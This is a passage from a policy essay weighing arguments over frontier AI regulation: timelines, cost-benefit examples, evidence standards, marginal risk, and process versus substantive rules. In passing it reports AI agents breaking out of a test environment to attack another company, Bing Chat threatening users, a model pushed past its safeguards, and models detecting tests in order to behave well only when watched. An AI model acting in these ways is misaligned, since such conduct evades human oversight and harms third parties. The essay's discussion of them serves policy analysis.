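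In the worked example, these measures are meant to lower q without imposing the full rule. Suppose q is 0.6. Waiting then costs 12.8 and acting now costs 10, so legislators should act now. But if a reporting requirement that costs 1 could cut q to 0.3, waiting with that requirement would cost 8.4, less than either. It is unknown whether real reporting rules would shorten the delay that much.

Winter and Bullock say their measures would cost AI companies very little. *Radical Optionality* (2026), LawAI's announcement of the essay, grants that some other safety measures do slow innovation. Winter and Bullock's best example of a low-cost measure is a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration, which they estimate would have required about five companies to email the government once every few months. The companies suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. Officials abandoned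 the unfinished rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. A rule that is easy to reverse, as Collingridge wanted, is also easy for the next government to drop before anyone has learned from it.

Winter and Bullock's argument also counts against the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025, which would have been a long commitment made with little information. Congress would have struggled to reverse the ban, since only 27 bills became federal law in 2023. Winter and Bullock would override state laws only after the federal government had decided what should replace them or that there should be no rules on the subject.

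The main objection is that officials will use whatever powers they have. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, admits he can't promise they won't, and compares the worry to giving the government a hammer and hoping it won't imagine nails. He and Winter left broader emergency powers off their list partly for this reason. They thought the government appeared to have misused such powers to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute.

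A long timeline weakens their proposal without defeating it. Bullock doesn't try to persuade readers who are certain that transformative AI won't arrive in their lifetimes, but thinks that even a small chance of it justifies preparing. The essay accepts that most of the preparation will have been unnecessary if progress stalls, because the waste would be mainly public money. It is much less clear about when to move from preparation to regulation. Winter and Bullock would act when it "becomes clear" that rules are necessary, and they also face Leicht's problem of finding a trigger that is neither vague nor easy to game.

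## Does a small chance of early arrival justify rules now?

A small chance of early arrival can justify a rule that costs little relative to the risk it removes. It is a much weaker reason for an expensive rule, or for one that delays useful technology. Supporters of regulation raise this possibility in reply to people who cite a late median forecast. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 usually also gives it some chance of arriving in the next five years, and a government that plans only for 2050 would have nothing ready if it came early.

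### Planning for more than the median

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) responded to Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars with an asteroid analogy. If astronomers detected a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a defence, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take.

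Russell's asteroid is certain to hit, so his comparison is about lead time. It is a good answer to someone who says that AGI will definitely come in the 2060s, but not to someone who doubts that it will come at all. TIME's *Stuart Russell* retells a similar story from Russell's book *Human Compatible*, in which aliens email humanity to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and get an out-of-office reply. The aliens' arrival is also certain, though its date is vague. To support the argument that a small chance of early arrival justifies rules now, the asteroid would need to have, say, a one-in-eight chance of hitting within five years.

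Helen Toner writes in the subtitle of her *Rising Tide* essay (Toner, 2025) that reaching human-level AI in the 2030s "should be jarring". Many self-described sceptics now give dates that once counted as short timelines, so by those standards they should be preparing too. Toner also recalls an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending the claim that advanced AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. For at least a decade, then, the case for preparing has depended on the chance of early arrival.

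One reader of Toner's essay thought that timelines had shortened mainly among people she knows in technology. Two months earlier, a room of computational physicists had laughed when asked whether AI might soon do their jobs, and said "not in our lifetimes". The reader granted that the physicists might know little about current AI, but suspected that technologists know little about current physics. The expert panel's median of 2050 also shows that some people who follow the subject still hold fairly long timelines.

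Toby Ord states the general principle most clearly in his essay for Forethought. He divides Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term: a 28% chance of arrival in the current one, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later still. On this forecast, a government that planned only for the most likely term would probably be planning for the wrong one. Ord also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, since it probably won't until events are under way, when only blunt responses will be left. He recommends hedging by putting more effort into planning for early arrival than its probability alone would warrant, because the world will be least prepared for it.

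Part of Ord's essay supports the case against early rules. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, he writes, different companies may be in the lead and the core technology may have changed, so people who take long timelines seriously should be less excited about approaches tailored to today's world. This concern applies more to a detailed rule about current models than to a well-staffed testing institute.

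A late median forecast isn't enough to dismiss the early-arrival reply, because it can still leave some chance of human-level AI arriving early. A sceptic also has to answer the kind of question Asya Bergal of AI Impacts asked in a 2020 talk, which was whether there was less than a 5% chance of human-level AI in the next 20 years.

### A worked example

The following example is illustrative, and its costs and losses are invented. Suppose the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year. If the median is m years away, the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived halves every m years, so:

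chance of arrival within t years = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

Ruth's median arrival date is 24 years away, close to the expert panel's 2050. By the formula, that implies about a 13% chance of arrival in the next five years. Sam's median is nine years away, which implies 32%.

Legislators propose a rule that costs $1bn a year for five years. If AGI arrives in that time, the expected loss is $1tn, which could mean a 10% chance of a $10tn catastrophe. The rule is worth having if its cost is less than the loss it prevents on average, so:

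chance needed = cost of the rule ÷ (share of the loss it removes × expected loss on arrival)

If the rule removes 5% of the loss, it saves $50bn if early arrival happens and costs $5bn. It is worth its cost if the chance of early arrival is above 10%, and both Ruth and Sam accept it. If it removes 2% of the loss, the chance must be above 25%, and only Sam accepts it. If it removes 1%, the chance must be above 50%, and both refuse it. The table shows some other changes.

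| Share of the loss removed | Yearly cost | Expected loss on arrival | Chance needed | Ruth (13%) | Sam (32%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $1bn | $1tn | 10% | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2% | $1bn | $1tn | 25% | Refuses | Accepts |
| 1% | $1bn | $1tn | 50% | Refuses | Refuses |
| 5% | $3bn | $1tn | 30% | Refuses | Accepts |
| 1% | $200m | $1tn | 10% | Accepts | Accepts |
| 1% | $1bn | $10tn | 5% | Accepts | Accepts |
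| 5% | $1bn | $100bn | 100% | Refuses | Refuses |

With the original cost and loss, Ruth and Sam disagree only if the rule removes between about 1.6% and 3.7% of the loss. Their median dates for AGI are 15 years apart, but the chances they give for its arrival in the next five years differ only by a factor of 2.4. The other numbers are much more uncertain. Nobody has measured how much a duty to publish safety plans reduces the risk of a catastrophe, and a guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. People who argue about when AGI will arrive may therefore actually disagree about whether the rule would work.

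Assuming a constant yearly chance of arrival favours early rules, because most forecasters think arrival is less likely at first. Ord's median is 12 years away, which under that assumption implies a 25% chance within five years, but he puts the chance at about 20%. At 20%, he would reject the rule that removes 2% of the loss, which would break even at 25%.

The expert panel's forecast makes a bigger difference. It implies about a 20% chance of arrival by 2039, after allowing for the chance that AGI doesn't come this century, whereas the formula gives Ruth 31%. If we spread that 20% evenly over the years to 2039, the chance for the next five years is about 8%. Ruth would then reject even the rule that removes 5% of the loss. A late median combined with a low chance of early arrival is a coherent reason to reject a rule of this size.

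The example includes only losses that follow AGI, although models well short of AGI can already carry out cyberattacks. It also leaves out anything regulators learn in the five years, which would make later rules better.

### Discounting remote harms

Some opponents think legislators should give remote harms very little weight, partly because economists usually value future losses below present ones. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a $1tn loss in 24 years counts as about $490bn today, and at 7% it counts as about $200bn. This is a fair objection to spending heavily now on a catastrophe in 2050.

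Discounting does little to weaken the argument that a small chance of early arrival justifies rules now, because that argument concerns losses in the next few years. The rule's costs fall in the same five years as the losses it might prevent, so discounting shrinks both by about the same proportion. An opponent who wants to rely on a discount rate must first show that early arrival is too unlikely to matter.

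"Remote" can also mean hard to foresee. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* recommends dismissing long-range forecasts made with low confidence. But having low confidence in a forecast of 2050 partly means believing that AGI could arrive earlier or later. Legislators who dismiss the forecast lose their reason for thinking that AGI won't come early, as well as their reason for thinking it will come at all.

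### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue against basing policy on such probabilities. They start from the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A policymaker who acts on a probability must therefore be able to explain where it came from, especially if the policy burdens some people much more than others. Their example is a ban on publishing a model's weights, which would require companies and users to give up something valuable because of a speculative risk.

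Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. Insurers' estimates may differ by about 20% depending on which drivers they count, and that's good enough for them. But nothing in the past closely resembles human extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have used the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these have no bearing on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

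Another way is to deduce the probability from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids, which makes Russell's comparison awkward for his side. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones, and can use nuclear test data to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is to assume that a machine would need about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less reliable and has no bearing on whether people would stay in control.

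The remaining way is to rely on a forecaster's judgement, but judgements about AI vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, but few people changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

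A good track record can't show whom to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a rival who is just as good except that she never gives a number below 1%. The rival overestimates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But only about 1% of events are rare enough for this to affect her score, and the effect on each is tiny. They calculate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with another.

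They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Metaculus also uses the logarithmic scoring rule, which gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who calls an event impossible and turns out to be wrong. A forecaster who is unsure between 0.01% and 1% therefore has good reason to report something near the top of that range.

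This seriously undermines the expected loss in the worked example. The superforecasters' median for the chance of the worst outcome is about one-eighth of the AI experts'. If the expected loss fell by the same factor, the rule that removes 5% of it would need an 80% chance of arrival to be worthwhile, instead of 10%, and both Ruth and Sam would reject it.

This objection is weaker against estimates of the chance of early arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones can help policymakers, because the events are neither unique nor rare and forecasters can build a track record. They object that the milestones are often defined too weakly. In 2024 Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the forecast, but the question defined parity by results on graduate exams. A forecast of AGI under a demanding definition is harder to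 check, though it still isn't a guess about a one-in-a-million event.

They want policies that make sense across a range of estimates and are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible, but they reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect to increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, who commented on the essay, pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. He accepted their test for a good policy, but wanted policies to be helpful on balance if the risk is high as well.

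Their test is also stricter than it sounds, because it excludes any rule whose only benefit is protection from catastrophe. Insurance would fail it too, since insurance isn't helpful on balance if the risk is negligible. They could answer that insurers have data on fires, while no one has comparable data on AI catastrophes. That is a good reason to be careful about how much to spend on protection, but a reporting requirement that costs a few staff salaries needs far less evidence than a ban on open models.

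### Tokson's reply

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, replied to them a few weeks later in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He says governments have long acted on risks they could only estimate, including climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. He thinks the principle about reasonable disagreement would invalidate a great many existing laws, and he is surely right, since reasonable people dispute the basis of many rules on drugs, land use and finance.

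When a technology poses a non-trivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify, Tokson recommends a maximin strategy, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He concludes that meaningful regulation of AI is better than waiting for clearer evidence, and calls SB 1047 a small step in the right direction.

Maximin is much more drastic than he suggests, because it doesn't use probabilities. Suppose for simplicity that arrival would certainly cost $1tn. The worst outcome is then a loss of $1tn without the rule and $995bn with the version that removes 1% of the loss, including that version's $5bn cost. Maximin therefore selects a rule that both Ruth and Sam refused, and would do so even if the chance of arrival were one in a million. In this example it amounts to assuming that AGI will certainly arrive within five years. It would even select a $900bn shutdown of the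 industry that prevented the whole loss, although at Ruth's 13% the shutdown would save only about $130bn on average.

Maximin can also count against the rules that Tokson likes. SB 1047 might have made an AI catastrophe less likely, but it couldn't have made one impossible. The worst outcome was the same with or without the bill, apart from the cost of complying, so a strict follower of maximin would have opposed it. Someone who thinks the worst outcome is a hostile government building powerful AI first could use the same strategy to oppose nearly any restriction. Tokson avoids some of this by limiting the strategy to "nontrivial" risks and to rules that reduce a "meaningful" one. But judging whether a risk is nontrivial or meaningful requires some estimate of its probability, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

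He also argues that people can estimate the risk of extinction after all, by breaking it into parts and multiplying their probabilities. He points to precedents for AI surpassing people at particular tasks, for systems pursuing goals their designers didn't intend, and for less capable species dying out when a more capable one arrives. But these precedents put only loose limits on each probability. If each of the three parts could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that a range this wide supports their argument.

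Tokson relies heavily on a survey in which, he says, a majority of AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. The tournament's median expert gave 3%, which doesn't support this. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), legal scholars who share his conclusion, describe the field more cautiously. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, they write that most experts who warn of an existential threat claim only that the risk is unclear and so can't be discounted, not that it is highly probable.

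Druzin and colleagues rely on the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law. It holds that when significant and irreversible harm is possible, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone preventive measures. They argue that it is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content.

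The precautionary principle is a weaker answer to the long-timeline argument than its supporters want. Under the principle, uncertainty is no excuse for postponing a preventive measure, so a legislator can't reject a rule merely because the date of AGI is unknown. But the principle doesn't determine how much to spend or which measure to choose, and the options range from a voluntary testing programme to a worldwide ban.

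Both sides of the 2024 dispute are partly right. Narayanan and Kapoor show that nobody has an estimate of extinction risk reliable enough to justify a costly restriction, and Tokson shows that the lack of a reliable estimate isn't evidence that the risk is small. They still disagree about the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on anyone who wants to limit freedom, while Tokson in effect places it on anyone who would do nothing about a possible catastrophe. But he also concedes that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers estimate that the uncertain benefits it impedes outweigh the uncertain harms, which means weighing costs and benefits again, with rough numbers.

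### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If a loss is large enough, even a tiny probability of it can justify any policy. Suppose the expected loss in the example is $1,000tn instead of $1tn. The rule that removes 1% of the loss is then worth its cost if the chance of early arrival is more than one in 2,000. Some people think the loss would be far greater. If extinction means losing every person who might ever live, reducing the risk of it outweighs everything else a government does. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God.

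Most current forecasts put the chance of early arrival itself too high to make it a Pascalian bet. Ord's one in five and even the 8% derived from the expert panel are ordinary risks. A sceptic would need a figure closer to Bergal's threshold to call the bet Pascalian. A 5% chance over 20 years, spread evenly, is about 1.3% over five years, and the $1bn-a-year rule would then have to remove nearly 40% of the loss to be worth its cost.

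The probability becomes small only when the steps after arrival are included. In the example, Ruth gives a 13% chance of arrival, and the chance of catastrophe on arrival is 10%. If the rule makes a catastrophe 5% less likely, the chance that it prevents one is about 1 in 1,500. Governments act on odds like these. The Netherlands built the sea defences of its most populous provinces to withstand a storm surge with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. But Dutch engineers could extrapolate from long records of tides, and nobody has such records for AI.

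One reasonable safeguard is to cap the assumed loss. A legislator could ask whether a rule would still be worth its cost if the worst outcome were a very bad pandemic or a long failure of the power grid. If so, she needn't take a view on the value of future generations. If the rule is justified only when the loss is close to infinite, the probability of that loss hardly affects the conclusion, and the same reasoning would support the opposite policy, since someone could claim an equally vast gain from building AI sooner.

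Precise numbers can also mislead the people who use them. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would set the limit for that label about a thousand times lower.

### The benefits a rule might delay

The example counts the loss if AGI arrives and goes badly but leaves out the gains if it goes well. If a rule delays those gains, an early arrival makes the delay matter sooner, so the chance of early arrival becomes an argument against the rule.

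Suppose that AGI would be worth an average of $1tn a year, less than 1% of world output. The rule that removes 5% of the loss saves $50bn on arrival, which is also what an 18-day delay would cost. If the rule delays AGI by longer than that, it does more harm than good, however likely early arrival is. The sooner someone expects AGI, the worse the rule then looks, so Sam, who has the shorter timeline, should oppose it more strongly than Ruth. The executive order of June 2026 asks for up to 30 days of early access to new models, but the government can do much of its testing while the company is still doing its own, so the delay could be shorter than 30 days.

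Warnings about lost benefits are older than the current debate. Russell quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, as saying that anyone who argues against AI is arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis. Russell answers that nobody would be building AI if it had no benefits, and that there will be no benefits if people fail to deal with the risks. He cites nuclear power, which several countries abandoned or announced plans to abandon after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. From 1991 to 2010, the world added about a tenth as much nuclear capacity each year as it had just before Chernobyl.

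His answer is strongest for extinction, which would end the benefits permanently. If the benefits would last a hundred years, a one-year delay loses 1% of them, so it is worth accepting if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor say no reliable number exists for questions like whether a given rule would do that. After a catastrophe that people would recover from, such as a $1tn cyberattack, most of the benefits would still come later, so the delay has to count in full. Winter and Bullock give the opposing account of the same history, complaining that regulation of nuclear power kept clean energy off the market and led to deaths.

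The argument that regulation means losing some of AI's benefits is far stronger against licensing, which can hold back a finished model, than against transparency rules. People who expect AGI soon have the most reason to take this argument seriously.

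## How much evidence should a rule require?

A ban on releasing a model needs much stronger evidence than a duty to publish its test results, because a ban does far more harm if the danger turns out not to be real. People who call the risks of frontier AI speculative often demand the same evidence for both. Their objection doesn't depend on when AGI will arrive, since someone who expects it next year can still say that nobody has shown it will be dangerous.

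### The call for evidence

Five days before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, seventeen researchers, including Fei-Fei Li, Arvind Narayanan and Dawn Song, published a short statement titled *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that evidence of AI's risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". They feared that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good.

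They expected much more powerful and risky models "in the near future" and wanted a system of early warnings as soon as possible. They also thought a registry of capable models might help. Their main proposal was a blueprint matching conditions, such as a particular model ability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. People who disagreed about what AI would do could then agree in advance on how to respond to each condition.

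Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should go beyond existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks, which he said were still mostly hypothetical. As examples of false alarms, he said that many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release and that others had expected deepfakes to skew the 2024 presidential election.

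False alarms are a fair reason to distrust predictions, but the GPT-2 alarm did very little harm. OpenAI held back the full model for about nine months and then released it. A mistaken licensing law would be much harder to undo.

Casado had appeared on stage with Song a few days before his essay came out. Brice (2024) reported in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* that Song complained about legislators rushing out ad hoc proposals and wanted more transparency and monitoring. Casado objected most to making developers liable. He also admitted that a venture capitalist has a bias and should not be driving the conversation, as he had done over SB 1047.

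### What marginal risk means

Marginal risk is the extra risk that AI adds to what people could already do with existing tools. Bommasani and colleagues suggested internet search engines as the comparison. If a would-be poisoner could find a recipe with a search engine, a model that supplies the same recipe adds almost no risk, even if its answer looks alarming. The trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with and without AI measured marginal risk, because the control group could use the internet.

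Casado defines marginal risk differently, as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental shift in policy. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that criminals carry out 100 serious ransomware attacks a year with existing tools and would carry out 300 with the help of a new model. The marginal risk would be 200 attacks a year under the researchers' definition but could be zero under Casado's, because ransomware isn't new. Legislators who adopted his definition might ignore a large increase in an existing type of crime.

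The result also depends on which existing tools a new model is compared with. In June 2026 the security expert Alex Stamos argued against the government's restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5. Amazon had gotten Fable to do things its safeguards should have stopped, but Stamos saw no evidence that these went beyond what GPT-5.5 or Chinese models could do, according to Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. This is a good argument against singling out one model. But if regulators compared each new model only with those already available, every model could pass while the total risk kept growing. Comparing models with search engines avoids that problem, although regulators may then blame one company for abilities that its rivals' models also have.

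Marginal risk is also hard to measure. Suppose AI doubled the share of novices who could finish laboratory tasks like those in the trial, from 5% to 10%. Researchers would need about 870 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual level of statistical significance, and the trial had 153. Few research groups could run a trial of that size for every new model, and the models would probably be out of date before the results came out.

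### The evidence that nobody collects

The fullest reply to the researchers' statement is *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by the computer scientists Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025). They agree that policy needs evidence, but think the existing evidence gives a distorted picture of the risks.

Evidence about AI risks is limited partly because developers choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for searching the web, sent threatening messages to some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and organisational choices that caused it, so other researchers could not learn from them.

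Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. They can quickly test whether a model insults a group of people, but detecting subtle bias in the words it uses to describe them takes much more work. And technology companies pay for much of the research. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of several prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had worked for or received money from large technology companies.

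Harms that have never happened leave no record. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. The example supports them only partly, because engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's seals on earlier flights and advised against the launch, but managers gave this evidence too little weight. That is a reason to count near misses as evidence, which an incident-reporting law would help people do.

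Casper and colleagues conclude that setting the standard of evidence too high can itself prevent people from meeting it. If legislators wait for proof of danger before requiring companies to disclose anything, that proof may never become public.

### Rules on what developers do and how they do it

To escape this circle, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their AI systems, while process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. They grant that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process regulation produces evidence.

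Criminal law works in a similar way. An American court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict someone, but a judge needs much less to let the police search a house. The police still need some grounds for suspicion, but health inspectors visit restaurants without suspecting anyone, because the visits are cheap and food poisoning is a known danger.

Casper and colleagues list fifteen measures that governments could adopt without first agreeing on which risks are real. The measures include registering frontier models with the government, incident reports, independent risk assessments and whistleblower protections. By the paper's count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, a government AI institute. California's SB 53 has since added some of the others at state level.

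They answer the objection that the paperwork would be a burden by saying that the leading companies have already promised to do much of it. They answer the fear that process rules would lead to stricter ones by saying that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers. The second reply is strong against someone who wants the public to know less, but weaker against someone who expects politicians to overreact. After Anthropic announced Mythos, President Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett called for developers to prove models safe before release, as drug companies must, according to Lawfare.

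The distinction between process and substantive rules is also less clear than it looks. Casper and colleagues observe that companies have a reason not to document the dangers of their products, since the documents may be used against them in court. They want the law to require such documents and to let courts compare a defendant's with its competitors'. A company that had recorded a serious danger would then take a legal risk by releasing the model. A rule that only requires documents would thus create some of the liability that Casado disliked in SB 1047. Process rules are usually less burdensome than substantive ones, but this one could still stop a release.

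### The comparison with tobacco and oil

Casper and colleagues think the demand for more evidence has a bad history. They invite readers to guess the sources of three statements calling for caution, which are hard to tell apart. One came from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from the 2024 letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047.

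That similarity proves little, since honest and dishonest sceptics would use much the same words. The historical cases are also a selected sample, since smoking, acid rain, damage to the ozone layer and climate change all turned out to be real dangers. But in 1977 Congress required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin after it caused bladder cancer in rats, then repealed the requirement in 2000 because the finding did not appear to apply to people. Nobody has counted how often the sceptics were right, so we can't use the history to estimate how likely they are to be wrong about AI.

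The tobacco companies behaved badly because they demanded evidence that they already had. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recount this history in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned after his veto. By 1954 the American Cancer Society had found a 52% higher death rate among smokers, and manufacturers were privately funding research that confirmed the danger while stressing uncertainty in public. The United States did not require warnings on cigarette packets until 1966. Similarly, the oil company Exxon described projections of global warming as uncertain, while its own researchers modelled future warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%.

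Nobody has shown that AI companies were hiding comparable evidence of catastrophic risk when they opposed SB 1047. The California study states that it isn't equating the motives of AI companies with those of tobacco or oil companies. Many AI companies publish their own warnings, and some may gain from them. Hiscott suggests that AI leaders could be stressing the dangers so that regulators will rely on them for advice. An essay on Lawfare described OpenAI's apology for the attack on Hugging Face as partly an advertisement for what its models could do. Evidence from AI companies could therefore exaggerate the danger as well as understate it.

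Casper and colleagues have better evidence of a conflict of interest. Five of the 2024 statement's seventeen authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies. The authors later added a note that several of them had other affiliations, without listing the affiliations. Readers deserved to know about these ties, but they don't make the argument wrong. Some of these authors were also asking for transparency requirements that would apply to companies like their own.

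Past misuse of demands for evidence is therefore a reason to question a present one, but not to dismiss it. A good test is to ask what evidence would change the speaker's mind. Transformer, an AI newsletter, argued in 2024 that people truly committed to evidence-based regulation should name concrete triggers for action. A tobacco executive could not have passed this test honestly, because the evidence that smoking was harmful already existed.

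### What both sides accept

The researchers who called for evidence now agree with most of Casper and colleagues' reply. Rishi Bommasani, the lead author of the 2024 statement, acknowledged in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that people have used the desire for evidence to delay regulation. He wanted policy to help produce evidence faster, so that a lack of it would not stop governments from acting. The two groups never disagreed much, and Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani and Song for discussions.

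In the California study, Bommasani and colleagues also broaden what counts as evidence to include simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with past technologies. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. Under this standard, legislators can act on a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

Casado's firm, a16z, accepts less, but it no longer opposes every rule on developers. Its proposal, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, supports a national transparency standard and government tests of whether models could help with weapons attacks or evade human control.

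| Measure | Bommasani and colleagues (2025) | Casper and colleagues | a16z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside testing | Yes, with legal protection for testers | Yes, required of developers | Yes, by a federal office, for national security abilities |
| Published information | Safety practices and test results | Risk assessments and safety plans, with redactions | Basic facts such as intended uses and supported languages |
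| Incident reports | Yes | Yes, required of developers | Only lets companies share information about cybercrime |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Not proposed |

The main disagreement is over whether companies should have to tell the public about dangers. The facts a16z would have companies disclose would help a customer choose a chatbot, but they would not have revealed that Mythos could find thousands of software vulnerabilities.

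a16z also doesn't always meet its own standard of evidence. It claims that AI adds no new net risk in cybersecurity because it helps both attackers and defenders. That conclusion would follow only if AI helped both sides equally, and a16z offers no evidence that it does. Attackers need one weakness, while defenders have to find and repair many, often in software that its owners rarely update.

### Has the evidence appeared?

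The 2024 statement set a high standard of evidence without saying what would meet it. Casado was more specific in January 2026, on the a16z podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?* He said it might make sense to regulate development if someone built a system they could not contain, or showed a risk that today's computers don't pose. In his view, nobody had shown either.

His colleague Jai Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal officer, then returned to timelines. He contrasted people who think AGI is close with engineers who say current systems won't get there, citing Yann LeCun. He said the conversation would be different if developers knew they were building Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films. Casado's test doesn't depend on whether AGI is close, since a system can escape its developer's control without being AGI.

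Six months later, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. This comes close to Casado's condition. He could reply that OpenAI regained control and that hacking is an old crime. But in his 2024 essay he gave internet worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, as an example of a new risk that had justified new policy. In 1988 a student, Robert Morris, released a worm to count the machines on the internet, and it compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day despite his attempts to stop it. Agents that break out of a test and attack another company are at least as good an example of a new class of risk.

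People on both sides also disagree about what the internet's history shows. Bommasani and colleagues note that researchers had warned about weak computer security since the 1970s. The government prosecuted Morris, but the weaknesses remained as the internet became a commercial network. Ramaswamy replies that nobody could have foreseen the effects of social media in 1998. They may both be right, because experts foresaw the security problems but few people foresaw what social media would become. Cyberattacks by AI agents are much more like the security problems, since they have already happened.

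The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. By mid-2025 Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. But the safeguards were a precaution, the test measured knowledge, and the novice trial found no clear effect on laboratory work. A critic who asked in 2024 for evidence that AI makes mass casualties more likely can still reasonably argue that it hasn't appeared.

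Better tests may not show how dangerous a model is, because models can often detect testing. A model that behaves well only during tests would appear safer than it is. Legislators who wait for test results may therefore have to rely on incident reports as well.

Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticizes officials for restricting Anthropic's models in June 2026 without publishing a threshold, technical finding or independent review. Anthropic said officials had given it only a verbal account of a narrow flaw, while David Sacks, a Trump ally, said the company had refused to fix it. Outsiders could not tell who was right. A law requiring published test results and independent review would have helped Anthropic challenge the order and the government defend it.

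## Do catastrophic-risk rules distract from present harms?

Nobody has shown that catastrophic-risk rules have reduced people's protection from present harms, such as biased hiring software, surveillance or deepfakes. In the best experiment on the subject, researchers tested the narrower claim that reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms, and mostly found that it doesn't. The evidence on what legislators, funders and journalists do is much thinner.

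### Two groups with different aims

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company forced her out over a paper on the harms of large language models. In June 2023, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), she called talk of AI as an existential threat a diversion tactic used by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the language-model paper, made a similar case that year in *Scientific American*. Both want stronger rules on bias, labour and surveillance.

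Company executives have made similar arguments for different reasons. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and that many predictions about its future abilities were speculative. Meta later opposed SB 1047, arguing that the law should target harmful uses. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) quotes IBM's Christina Montgomery asking senators for rules on specific uses of AI, "not regulating the technology itself".

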